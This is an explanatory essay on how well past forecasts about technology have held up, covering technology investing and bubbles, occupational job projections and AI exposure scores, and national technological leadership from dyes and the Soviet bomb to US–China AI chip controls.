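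The success rate of thematic funds depends heavily on the period measured. Morningstar's *Global Thematic Funds Landscape* (2022) put it at more than half for the three years to the end of 2021, but at only one in ten over 15 years. An investor looking at recent results at the end of 2021 would have seen funds that usually succeeded. Over the next two years, assets in thematic funds fell by 45%.

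A success rate of 5 to 10% may not make thematic funds much worse than other funds that try to choose winners. Regular scorecards from S&P Dow Jones Indices show that roughly nine in ten American funds whose managers pick shares in large companies fall behind the S&P 500 over 15 years. For most savers, the better comparison is a cheap fund that holds the whole market.

Investors in thematic funds can also do much worse than the funds. In one example from Morningstar, a clean-energy fund gained 17.6% a year but its investors lost 5.5%, because most of them bought late. This can happen when, for example, one person puts £100 into a new fund and it doubles to £200 in a year. The gain attracts others, who add £1,800, and the fund then falls by 30%. The fund's return is 40% over two years, or about 18% a year, but its investors put in £1,900 and have £1,400 left.

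### Whether technology bubbles are mistakes

People often call a rise and fall like Cisco's a bubble, meaning the price was higher than any sensible forecast could justify. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that prices that later fall this way can be reasonable when investors pay them.

Part of their case is that uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable. Suppose a company will pay £1 a share next year, and investors want a return of 12% a year. If the payment is certain to grow by 5% a year for ever, the share is worth £14.29. If the payment is equally likely to grow by 0% or 10% a year for ever, the share is worth the average of £8.33 and £50, which is £29.17. Expected growth is 5% either way, but the uncertain share is worth about twice as much. Nobody could know in 1998 how large an internet company would become,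 so high prices alone did not show that investors were foolish.

Pástor and Veronesi then explain why prices fall even if nobody has made a mistake. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, and investors can reduce the risk by holding other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, nobody can avoid the risk, so investors demand a higher return and pay less for shares. The pattern is clear only afterwards, because many promising technologies never spread and investors can't know beforehand which will. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their model in American railway shares from 1830 to 1861 and in internet shares from 1992 to 2005.

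The best evidence on the other side comes from cases where uncertainty can't explain the price. In March 2000 the network company 3Com sold 5% of Palm, its handheld computer business, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at slightly more than 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed at $95 on its first day, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145, but it closed at $82. The economists Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler calculated that investors were valuing the rest of 3Com, a working business with plenty of cash, at minus $22 billion. However uncertain investors were about Palm's future, they could have got its shares for much less by buying 3Com. Traders had trouble correcting the price because there were few Palm shares to borrow and sell.

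Investors also bid up the shares of companies that changed their names. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement, and those with little internet business gained about as much as the others. Pástor and Veronesi's model can explain why internet shares were expensive, but not these two cases. Probably some of the rise in the late 1990s was a fair price for uncertainty and some was a mistake, but nobody has found a reliable way to measure each part.

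Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch took a different approach in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). They compared 88 technologies over about 150 years, including ones that never produced a bubble, which avoids the hindsight selection in studies of famous crashes. Four conditions made a bubble more likely:

- People were very uncertain about how the technology would make money.
- Inexperienced investors were buying shares.
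- Investors could buy companies that did little except the new technology.
- The technology made a good story.

Radio and aviation in the 1920s met these conditions, and both had a boom and a crash. The British electric companies of 1882 fit well too, since thirty-nine of them offered the public a direct stake in an exciting invention. The Railway Mania fits less well, because Campbell and Turner classed very few of its investors as naive. Dimson and colleagues likewise conclude that new technologies do not always produce bubbles, and that a bubble does not always mean poor long-term returns. American technology shares rose about ninefold in the five years to March 2000, then fell by 82%. Someone who bought these shares in 1995 and held them for twenty years still earned 10.5% a year, against 9.9% for the American market.

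Selling whenever prices have risen sharply is not a reliable rule. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) found 40 cases since 1926 in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled within two years and far outran the market. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. In many of the others they kept rising, so the average return across all 40 cases was not unusually low. An investor who sold after every such rise would have avoided all 21 crashes but missed the later gains in the other cases.

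## Checking forecasts about occupations

An investor who distrusts forecasts of winners can buy a fund that holds the whole market, but a student usually has to choose one occupation and may train for it for years. Forecasting an occupation's future requires estimating how many people employers will still want once a machine can do part of the work.

### From tasks to jobs

Most forecasts of how AI will affect jobs follow four steps:

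1. List the tasks in each occupation, usually from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that draws on interviews with workers.
2. Judge which of these tasks a machine can do.
3. Give each occupation a score, such as the share of its tasks that a machine can do.
4. Infer that occupations with high scores will lose jobs.

The last step often fails because demand can grow as prices fall. Suppose 100 translators each need ten hours to translate a document, and software takes over four of those hours. If customers order as many documents as before, 60 translators can do the work. But competition may cut the price by 40%, and customers may then order more. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

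| Price elasticity | Documents ordered (100 before) | Translators employed (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 77 |
| 1 | 167 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 215 | 129 |

The same software can remove 40 jobs or add 29, and you can't tell which will happen from a list of tasks. Between 2008 and 2018, as machine translation improved, the number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose by 49%. Michael Handel reports this figure in a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes official ten-year projections for several hundred occupations. Handel warns that growth in demand can also end. For example, warehouse jobs will start to fall if online shopping stops growing while warehouses keep automating.

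Employers can also regroup tasks. A law firm that buys software to review documents may give its staff other work instead of dismissing them. Forecasts based on job titles can also be wrong because one title covers many kinds of work. Some estimates put the number of American drivers threatened by self-driving trucks at three million, but only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks. Some heavy-truck drivers operated cement mixers and other vehicles that rarely travel the long highway routes best suited to the software. Rules and legal liability can delay adoption too, as they have in radiology.

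### How accurate the official projections are

To project employment by occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first projects how many people each industry will employ, then multiplies by the share of that industry's workers in each occupation. Flight attendants, for example, made up 25.8% of the workers at scheduled airlines in 2019 (Atalay 2020, *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*). A new technology affects occupations partly by changing these shares, which BLS has had the most trouble projecting. Veneri (1997) found that mistakes about the shares caused more of the error in the projections for 1984 to 1995 than mistakes about the size of industries did.

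BLS projections should at least beat a baseline that assumes every occupation keeps its present share of all jobs. Reviewers compare the two by the percentage of jobs that would have to move to a different occupation for each to match the outcome. The first row below comes from *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005). The other rows are derived from figures in BLS's own reviews, the latest of which is *Occupational Projections Evaluation*.

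| Period | Jobs in the wrong occupation, BLS | Jobs in the wrong occupation, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| 2008–18 | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| 2014–24 | 9.8% | 10.6% |

BLS beat the baseline each time, but its error was less than 10% smaller. BLS also has to leave out of its reviews any occupations whose official definitions changed during the period, because their earlier and later figures aren't comparable. New technology probably created or reshaped some of those occupations.

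BLS has been right more often about whether an occupation would grow or shrink than about whether it would grow faster than the economy, which is what students need to know. For 2008 to 2018, it correctly projected growth or decline 78% of the time. For 2014 to 2024, it was right about 19 of 22 broad groups of occupations (86%), but 18 of the groups grew, so predicting growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time. BLS was right about which occupations would grow faster than the economy only 52% of the time for 2008 to 2018, and 57 or 58% of the time in other BLS reviews of individual occupations.

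BLS projections for single occupations can be far off. Stekler and Thomas found an average error of 45% across 338 occupations, or 15% when larger occupations counted for more. Only 6 of the 20 occupations that BLS expected to grow fastest were among the 20 that did. For nine broad groups, BLS had less than half the error of a baseline that extended the growth of the previous 12 years, but it and the baseline did about equally well on most of the other measures in the study.

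Some of the errors came from overestimating or underestimating technological change. Two BLS economists who reviewed the 1988–2000 projections found that BLS had expected automation that did not happen, so some occupations grew more than projected. In 2010, BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7% over the decade, but it fell by almost half.

A longer test gives a similar result. Maxim Massenkoff, an economist, used a language model to turn 80 years of BLS's occupational outlooks into numbers. According to Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025), the occupations that BLS expected to grow strongly grew more than the others. But its forecasts were only slightly better than assuming that each occupation would grow as it had in the previous decade. One forecast missed because BLS was wrong about adoption. In 1963 it expected jobs for pilots to grow more slowly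 because airlines would use supersonic planes, which would need fewer crews to carry the same traffic.

Extending past trends works fairly well because most occupations change slowly. Handel studied 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018 and found that 15% of them, with 9% of the jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. Someone who forecasts such a steep fall is predicting something uncommon, especially for a large occupation.

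### The 47% estimate

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within perhaps "a decade or two". With the help of machine-learning experts, they marked 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to separate the two groups using traits from the O*NET occupational database, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The model gave lower probabilities to occupations that required more originality, persuasion, negotiation or caring for others. They counted occupations with a probability of at least 70% as high risk.

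Frey and Osborne's 47% was an estimate of the share of jobs machines could do, not the share employers would cut, though many readers took it to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear. As a forecast of job losses, it would be failing badly, since total employment in the United States grew by 12.9% between 2014 and 2024. The estimate also depends on treating each occupation as a single unit. In a 2016 OECD paper, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked instead at what individual workers did and put 9% of American jobs at high risk.

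The probabilities were more useful for ranking occupations. Atalay found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 18.5% of the differences in growth between occupations from 2010 to 2019 (measured by R²), while BLS's projections explained 25.6%. The two together explained about a third, so the probabilities contained some information that BLS had missed. The probabilities also closely tracked an older measure of how routine each job was, so much of their success may come from the long decline of routine work.

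A later test gave weaker results. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024 for 70 occupations. On average, high-risk occupations shrank by 3% and moderate-risk ones by 6%, the reverse of the predicted order, although both did worse than low-risk ones. The sample is small enough that a single occupation can change the result. Frey and Osborne gave fashion models a 98% chance of automation, but employment of fashion models rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk group shrank by about 6%, the same as the moderate-risk group. Employment of telemarketers fell by 51%, consistent with their 99% probability.

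Frey and Osborne also misjudged which tasks would stay difficult to automate. Writing, programming and customer service involve the skills they thought would protect workers, but language models now do much of this work. Their ranking of occupations therefore depends on a 2013 technology forecast that has proved inaccurate.

### Bank tellers and radiologists

The most popular example of a failed forecast about jobs is that cash machines would reduce the number of bank tellers. The machines took over the tellers' main task, yet the number of American tellers did not fall for decades. The economist James Bessen explained that the average urban branch cut its tellers from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but because this made branches cheaper to run, banks opened 43% more of them. Together, these changes would reduce the number of urban tellers by only about 7%. Tellers also spent more of their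 time selling loans and credit cards.

Cheaper branches explain only part of the growth. Governments also lifted legal limits on where banks could open branches during those years, so the total would probably have risen somewhat anyway. The number of tellers in the United States later fell from about 600,000 in 2008 to about 350,000 by 2024, as customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. A 1975 prediction that machines would eliminate most tellers' jobs was wrong for more than thirty years but had become much more accurate by 2024.

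In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. He allowed that it might take ten. An American doctor who began specialist training that year would have qualified in about 2021, as the five years ended.

The advice turned out to be wrong. According to the magazine *Works in Progress*, American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

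The best evidence on the technical half of the forecast comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group, while in the other group AI software sorted the scans by risk and most needed only one radiologist. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial's main outcome, the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

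Hinton was therefore right that AI would become very useful for reading scans, but the trial tested radiologists working with software, not software alone. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. *Works in Progress* cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans. If AI saved 44% of that time on every kind of scan, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's working week, and doctors can fill that time by ordering more scans. Liability also slows replacement, because some American malpractice insurers will not cover a diagnosis that software makes alone.

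### The exposure scores in use since 2023

After chatbots became popular, researchers replaced Frey and Osborne's probabilities with AI exposure scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. The most widely used come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who began publishing them in 2023. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes without lowering its quality. In their middle version, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 if neither would be enough. An occupation with ten tasks, four scoring 1 and two scoring 0.5, has an exposure of 0.5. Construction workers score about 0.07 on average, and computer and mathematical occupations score 0.74.

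Other scores use records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic counts how often people use its chatbot, Claude, for each task, and separates requests that hand Claude the whole task from those in which the user works with it. Researchers at Microsoft scored occupations using 200,000 conversations that people had with the company's Copilot assistant in 2024.

High exposure does not necessarily mean fewer jobs, because a tool that halves the time for a task can help workers or replace them. Broady and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2024, employment grew 4% in the 38 occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell 1% in the 35 with the lowest. We can learn little about the future from this comparison, though, because most of the period came before people used chatbots at work, and the scores date from 2024.

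Tests on earlier periods also give the scores modest support. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) found only a weak relationship between how automated American occupations were in 2005 and how their employment changed over the next ten years. Most of the change in what workers did happened within occupations. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025) used monthly unemployment records from every American state for 2010 to 2020. Each exposure score predicted unemployment poorly on its own, but a combination explained an additional 18% of the variation beyond factors such as education, skills and region. A forecast based on one score may therefore depend on which score is chosen.

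### What has happened to jobs since 2022

The best-known evidence that some people are already losing jobs to AI is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used payroll records from ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Eloundou's scores and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

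They found no general loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

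Two details make AI a more plausible cause. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. It was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still present the results as early signs, not proof, that AI is responsible. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) agree that young people in these jobs are struggling, but reject AI as the explanation.

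The main objection is that exposed jobs began to deteriorate before ChatGPT was launched. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that someone in each broad occupation was claiming benefits. This risk began to rise in exposed occupations in early 2022, months before the launch, and then levelled off. It closely followed interest rates, and once Frank and colleagues allowed for them, the launch explained almost nothing more. In millions of LinkedIn profiles, they also found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs less often than earlier classes, and that this shortfall began before the launch.

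The two studies can both be right about layoffs. A firm that stops hiring graduates creates few unemployment insurance claims, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim. The studies conflict more directly over hiring. Frank and colleagues' graduate data suggest that the hiring trouble started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, but those data end in December 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Higher interest rates probably explain part of the early decline, but they explain the recent widening less well.

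Other evidence is just as divided:

- In France, Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could see no fall in total employment.
- Statistics Canada, in a study that news outlets covered in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.
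- In California, claims for unemployment insurance showed no surge from exposed occupations up to May 2026, but they did rise among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, according to California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026).
- In Denmark, a study that Frank and colleagues cite found near-universal use of chatbots in workplaces that supported them, and no measurable effect on earnings.

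The French result resembles the American one, but the Canadian result is a reason to doubt that AI fully explains them. None of these studies supports a forecast of mass job losses by 2026. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because AI systems are improving quickly. Frank and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, so even data from 2025 reflect weaker tools than employers now have.

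Job totals can also overstate the harm to workers when an occupation declines. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* found that Swedish workers whose occupations declined lost at most about 2 to 5% of their earnings between 1985 and 2013, compared with similar workers in other occupations. Many could move to other work or stay until they retired. This is little reassurance to a 22-year-old today, because the American gap comes mostly from people whom firms never hired, and the study covered only existing workers.

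## Checking forecasts about countries

Governments that restrict exports or subsidise an industry to protect a technological lead are acting on a forecast about countries. "Country X will win" can mean any of four claims:

1. Invention: its people develop the technology first.
2. Production: its firms make and sell the most.
3. Use: its businesses and households put the technology to work across the economy.
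4. Power: it turns these gains into wealth, military strength or influence over other countries.

Each claim needs different evidence, and each can be true of a different country. An Englishman made the first successful synthetic dye, German firms later made most of the world's dyes, and the United States became the richest large economy of the period.

### Ding's case for wide use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain most by spreading a general-purpose technology, one such as electricity that nearly every industry can use. He told China Leadership Monitor, in *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, that a technology has a significant effect only when it reaches its potential users. He disagrees with the common view that a great power rises by almost monopolising innovation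 in a few new industries, or "leading sectors". *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a book review from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner for that view. Ding's argument rests on three cases.

| Period | Country that gained most | Narrow lead that mattered less | Wide use that mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery in many trades |
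| Late 19th century to 1914 | United States | Germany's chemicals | Machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| Late 20th century | United States | Japan's consumer electronics and chips | Computers throughout the economy |

Ding explains the differences mainly by skills, arguing that a country needs many ordinary engineers trained to common standards more than it needs a few brilliant laboratories. The United States before 1914 had weaker science than Germany, but its colleges trained many mechanical engineers.

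Ding studied only three cases, and he chose them knowing who had won. He also has trouble separating the effects of a technology's wide use from those of a country's size and wealth. The United States had a huge home market and plentiful coal, oil and land, and rich countries can afford to adopt machines sooner. Ding accepts some of these limits, and told a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was explaining only how technology helped Britain to lead in productivity, not the whole of Britain's rise. Some technologies, most clearly the atomic bomb, also give a country power without spreading at all.

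### Dyes and electricity before 1914

Britain started well in both chemicals and electricity. William Perkin made his purple dye from coal tar in London in 1856. His teacher, the German chemist August Wilhelm von Hofmann, predicted in his official report on the London exhibition of 1862 that England would soon become the greatest colour-producing country in the world, and might one day send blue dye made from coal to India, which grew indigo. The prediction was sensible because Britain had the coal and the largest textile industry.

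Hofmann was right that synthetic dyes would replace natural ones, but wrong about which country would lead the industry. The German company BASF began selling synthetic indigo in 1897 and ruined most of India's indigo trade within about fifteen years. By 1913 German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and British mills imported most of theirs. Hofmann had returned to Germany in 1865 to teach in Berlin. Germany had trained many more chemists than Britain, and its companies employed them in research laboratories.

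In 1882 Britain had Michael Faraday's discoveries in electricity, one of the first practical lamps and plenty of investors. It also had William Siemens, who completed an electric railway at Portrush in the north of Ireland in 1883. He died weeks later, and his brother Werner, who ran the family firm from Berlin, largely confined the London branch to telegraph cables. American and German manufacturers looked for customers who would use power at all hours, above all electric tramways, because steady use spread the cost of the generators. By 1913 Germany made about twice as much electrical equipment as Britain. The average Londoner used about 110 kilowatt-hours a year around 1912, compared with 170 in Berlin and 310 in Chicago, according to the historian Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983).

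Some people in Britain foresaw that it would be overtaken. In 1878 the politician William Gladstone wrote in an American magazine that the United States would probably take Britain's commercial leadership. He based this forecast on land, resources and population, so it didn't depend on any view about electricity or chemicals. He was right but gave no date, and by later estimates total American output had already passed Britain's in the early 1870s. In *Made in Germany* (1896), the journalist Ernest Williams warned that British industrial supremacy was turning into a myth. He was largely right about chemicals, but Britain still built more than half of the world's merchant ships in 1913.

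| Claim | Leader by about 1913 |
|---|---|
| Invention | Shared; Germany in chemistry |
| Production of dyes | Germany, by a very wide margin |
| Production of electrical equipment | The United States and Germany |
| Use of electricity | The United States |
| Output per person | The United States, slightly ahead of Britain; Germany about a quarter below Britain |

Germany's lead in chemicals did not make Germans richer than the British in output per person, which supports Ding. But American factories made their largest gains from electricity only after 1919, so electricity cannot explain why the United States was ahead by 1913. Ding accepts this and credits machine tools instead. The First World War is better evidence for the leading-sector view. The British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrate it needed for explosives, but German chemical firms replaced it by making ammonia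 from nitrogen in the air. Germany could not have fought for four years without its lead in this one industry.

### How long the American bomb monopoly would last

After the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, American officials had to estimate when the Soviet Union would have one. These forecasts are unusually easy to score because they concern one country and one device, and the first Soviet test has an exact date, 29 August 1949.

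| Made in | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | 1960–65, more likely 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | About 1947 | About 2 years too early |
| 1946 | Irving Langmuir, chemist | About 1949 | None |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
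| October 1946 | US central intelligence | 1950–53 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 | At least 16 months too late |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 remotely possible | Nearly 4 years too late |
| July 1949 | Joint committee of US agencies | The same | The same |

Langmuir's estimate comes from Time's *Science*, and most of the others come from two historical studies. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the public and private guesses, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) follows the intelligence estimates. Langmuir had visited the Soviet Union in 1945 and respected its scientists, but many people were guessing, so somebody was likely to name the right year.

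The intelligence analysts based their estimate mainly on how much uranium the Soviets could get. Geological surveys from before the war showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the known supply elsewhere. The analysts then assumed that the Soviets would at best match the American pace. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had no more than a small test reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet test.

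Steury blames the analysts for relying on American experience, but their wrong starting date caused more of the error. The Soviets started their first reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval between first reactor and first test to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the Soviet test. The match is partly luck, because worse ore slowed the Soviets while spies in the American project sped them up. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, reports that espionage saved them a year or two.

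The analysts also had evidence that their figures for uranium were too low. In January 1947 an informant reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American factories made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for separating uranium metal from its ore, and 30 tons could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium. The June 1947 report noted that the calcium was evidence of two large reactors, but concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore to run them.

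By July 1948 the agency had accepted that Soviet reserves were larger. But the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memo to President Truman, used the new figure only to raise the number of bombs the Soviets might have by 1955. It left the date of the first bomb unchanged.

In a covering note a year later, the State Department described the July 1949 estimate as the first supported by reliable intelligence. Analysts had found a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need, and no sign of the pure graphite that others use. The State Department wrote that if the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor that had been running since June 1948.

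On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust over the Pacific, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months", but he was measuring from mid-1950, which his memo had called remotely possible.

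Gordin found that people with more secret information tended to give later dates for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Groves knew he controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought Soviet industry was too weak to build a bomb soon. According to War on the Rocks, he was still writing in June 1948 that the Soviets would need at least a decade even with complete American blueprints. The obstacles Groves named did slow the Soviets, but he did not allow for how much Stalin would make the country sacrifice.

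People also kept predicting a Soviet bomb in "five years" long after that estimate was out of date. They gave it in 1945, 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the day they were speaking. Few said whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. The armed services tended to predict dates that suited them. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet one early, and the Navy expected it late.

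### The Japanese challenge in computing

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary speech. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing and called for a national effort in response. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz (2024) recalls a wider fear in Washington that Japan would become the leading economic power through its dominance in electronics and semiconductors.

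The forecast about production looked accurate for several years. Japanese firms made about half of the world's chips by value in 1988, well ahead of American firms. But the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without a commercially successful product, because cheap general-purpose computers had improved faster than its specialised machines. American firms regained the lead in chips in 1993, and Japan's share had fallen to about a tenth by 2020. South Korea took over much of the memory business and Taiwan much of the manufacturing, though Americans who worried about Japan in the 1980s rarely mentioned either country.

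Ding's explanation is that Americans used computers more widely. By the mid-1990s the United States had nearly three times as many personal computers per person as Japan, and American universities trained far more software engineers. A rising yen and American trade pressure also hurt Japanese chip makers, so wider use of computers probably isn't the whole explanation. The forecasters mistook a lead in making memory chips for a lead in computing.

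### Forecasts about AI and national advantage

The best-known regional forecast, the consultancy PwC's *Sizing the Prize* (2017), estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. China's output would be about 26% higher than without AI, North America's 14.5% higher and Latin America's about 5% higher. PwC expected North America to gain faster at first and China to pull ahead later, partly because manufacturing is a larger share of China's economy. PwC sells advice on AI, so it had a reason to publish large numbers.

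Nobody will be able to tell whether these figures were right, even in 2030, because they compare the economy with an imaginary one without AI, which we can't observe. Any smaller result would also be consistent with the words "up to". Economists may eventually estimate AI's effect on each region, but their estimates will depend on their assumptions about what would have happened without it.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who now invests in Chinese start-ups, gave more exact numbers in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He divided AI into four fields and estimated how capability in each was split between China and the United States at the time, and how it would be split five years later.

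| Field | China–US in 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet services, such as recommendations | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business software | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Recognising faces, speech and surroundings | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Self-driving vehicles and robots | 10–90 | 50–50 |

The forecasts have a date but no measure, so anyone checking them has to choose one. The last row looks reasonable, since companies in both countries were running driverless taxis by 2023. But Lee had no separate field for general-purpose chatbots, which became the centre of the industry after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He had also argued that AI was moving from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which China's data and entrepreneurs would count for more than elite research, but American research then produced the most important new product. Lee's emphasis on implementation resembles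 Ding's emphasis on wide use, but Ding is more doubtful that China is good at putting technology to wide use.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, first overestimated China's progress in AI and then underestimated it. In November 2017 he endorsed the Chinese government's ambitions as credible, saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. The first two predictions were wrong. In May 2024 he said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead. Eight months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests as a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

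### Predictions about the chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. James Lewis, of the think tank CSIS, told Reuters that the rules would set China back years but that China would not give up making chips. In January 2023 Peter Wennink, then head of the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, predicted that China would eventually build the machines itself. The controls were reducing ASML's sales, which gave him a reason to doubt them.

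Lewis's forecast has held up for computing capacity. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the United States' share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. It estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures of the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power supply, and from that how many chips it could run. The estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in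 Tennessee, and the top of the range is about 12%.

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best closed models reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures compare open models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between China and the United States.

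Several things could explain how China stays so close with so little computing power. Research methods spread quickly, and a company can train a strong model on a small part of a country's chips. Smugglers also evaded the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, although the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. A chip shortage may hinder serving customers more than training models. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

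Chinese firms are also moving to domestic chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) described one such plan in September. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, V4.1 Flash. This is evidence against the expectation that the controls would leave Chinese firms without a usable alternative, though it does not show that Huawei's chips can also replace Nvidia's for training new models, which is more demanding than answering users' requests.

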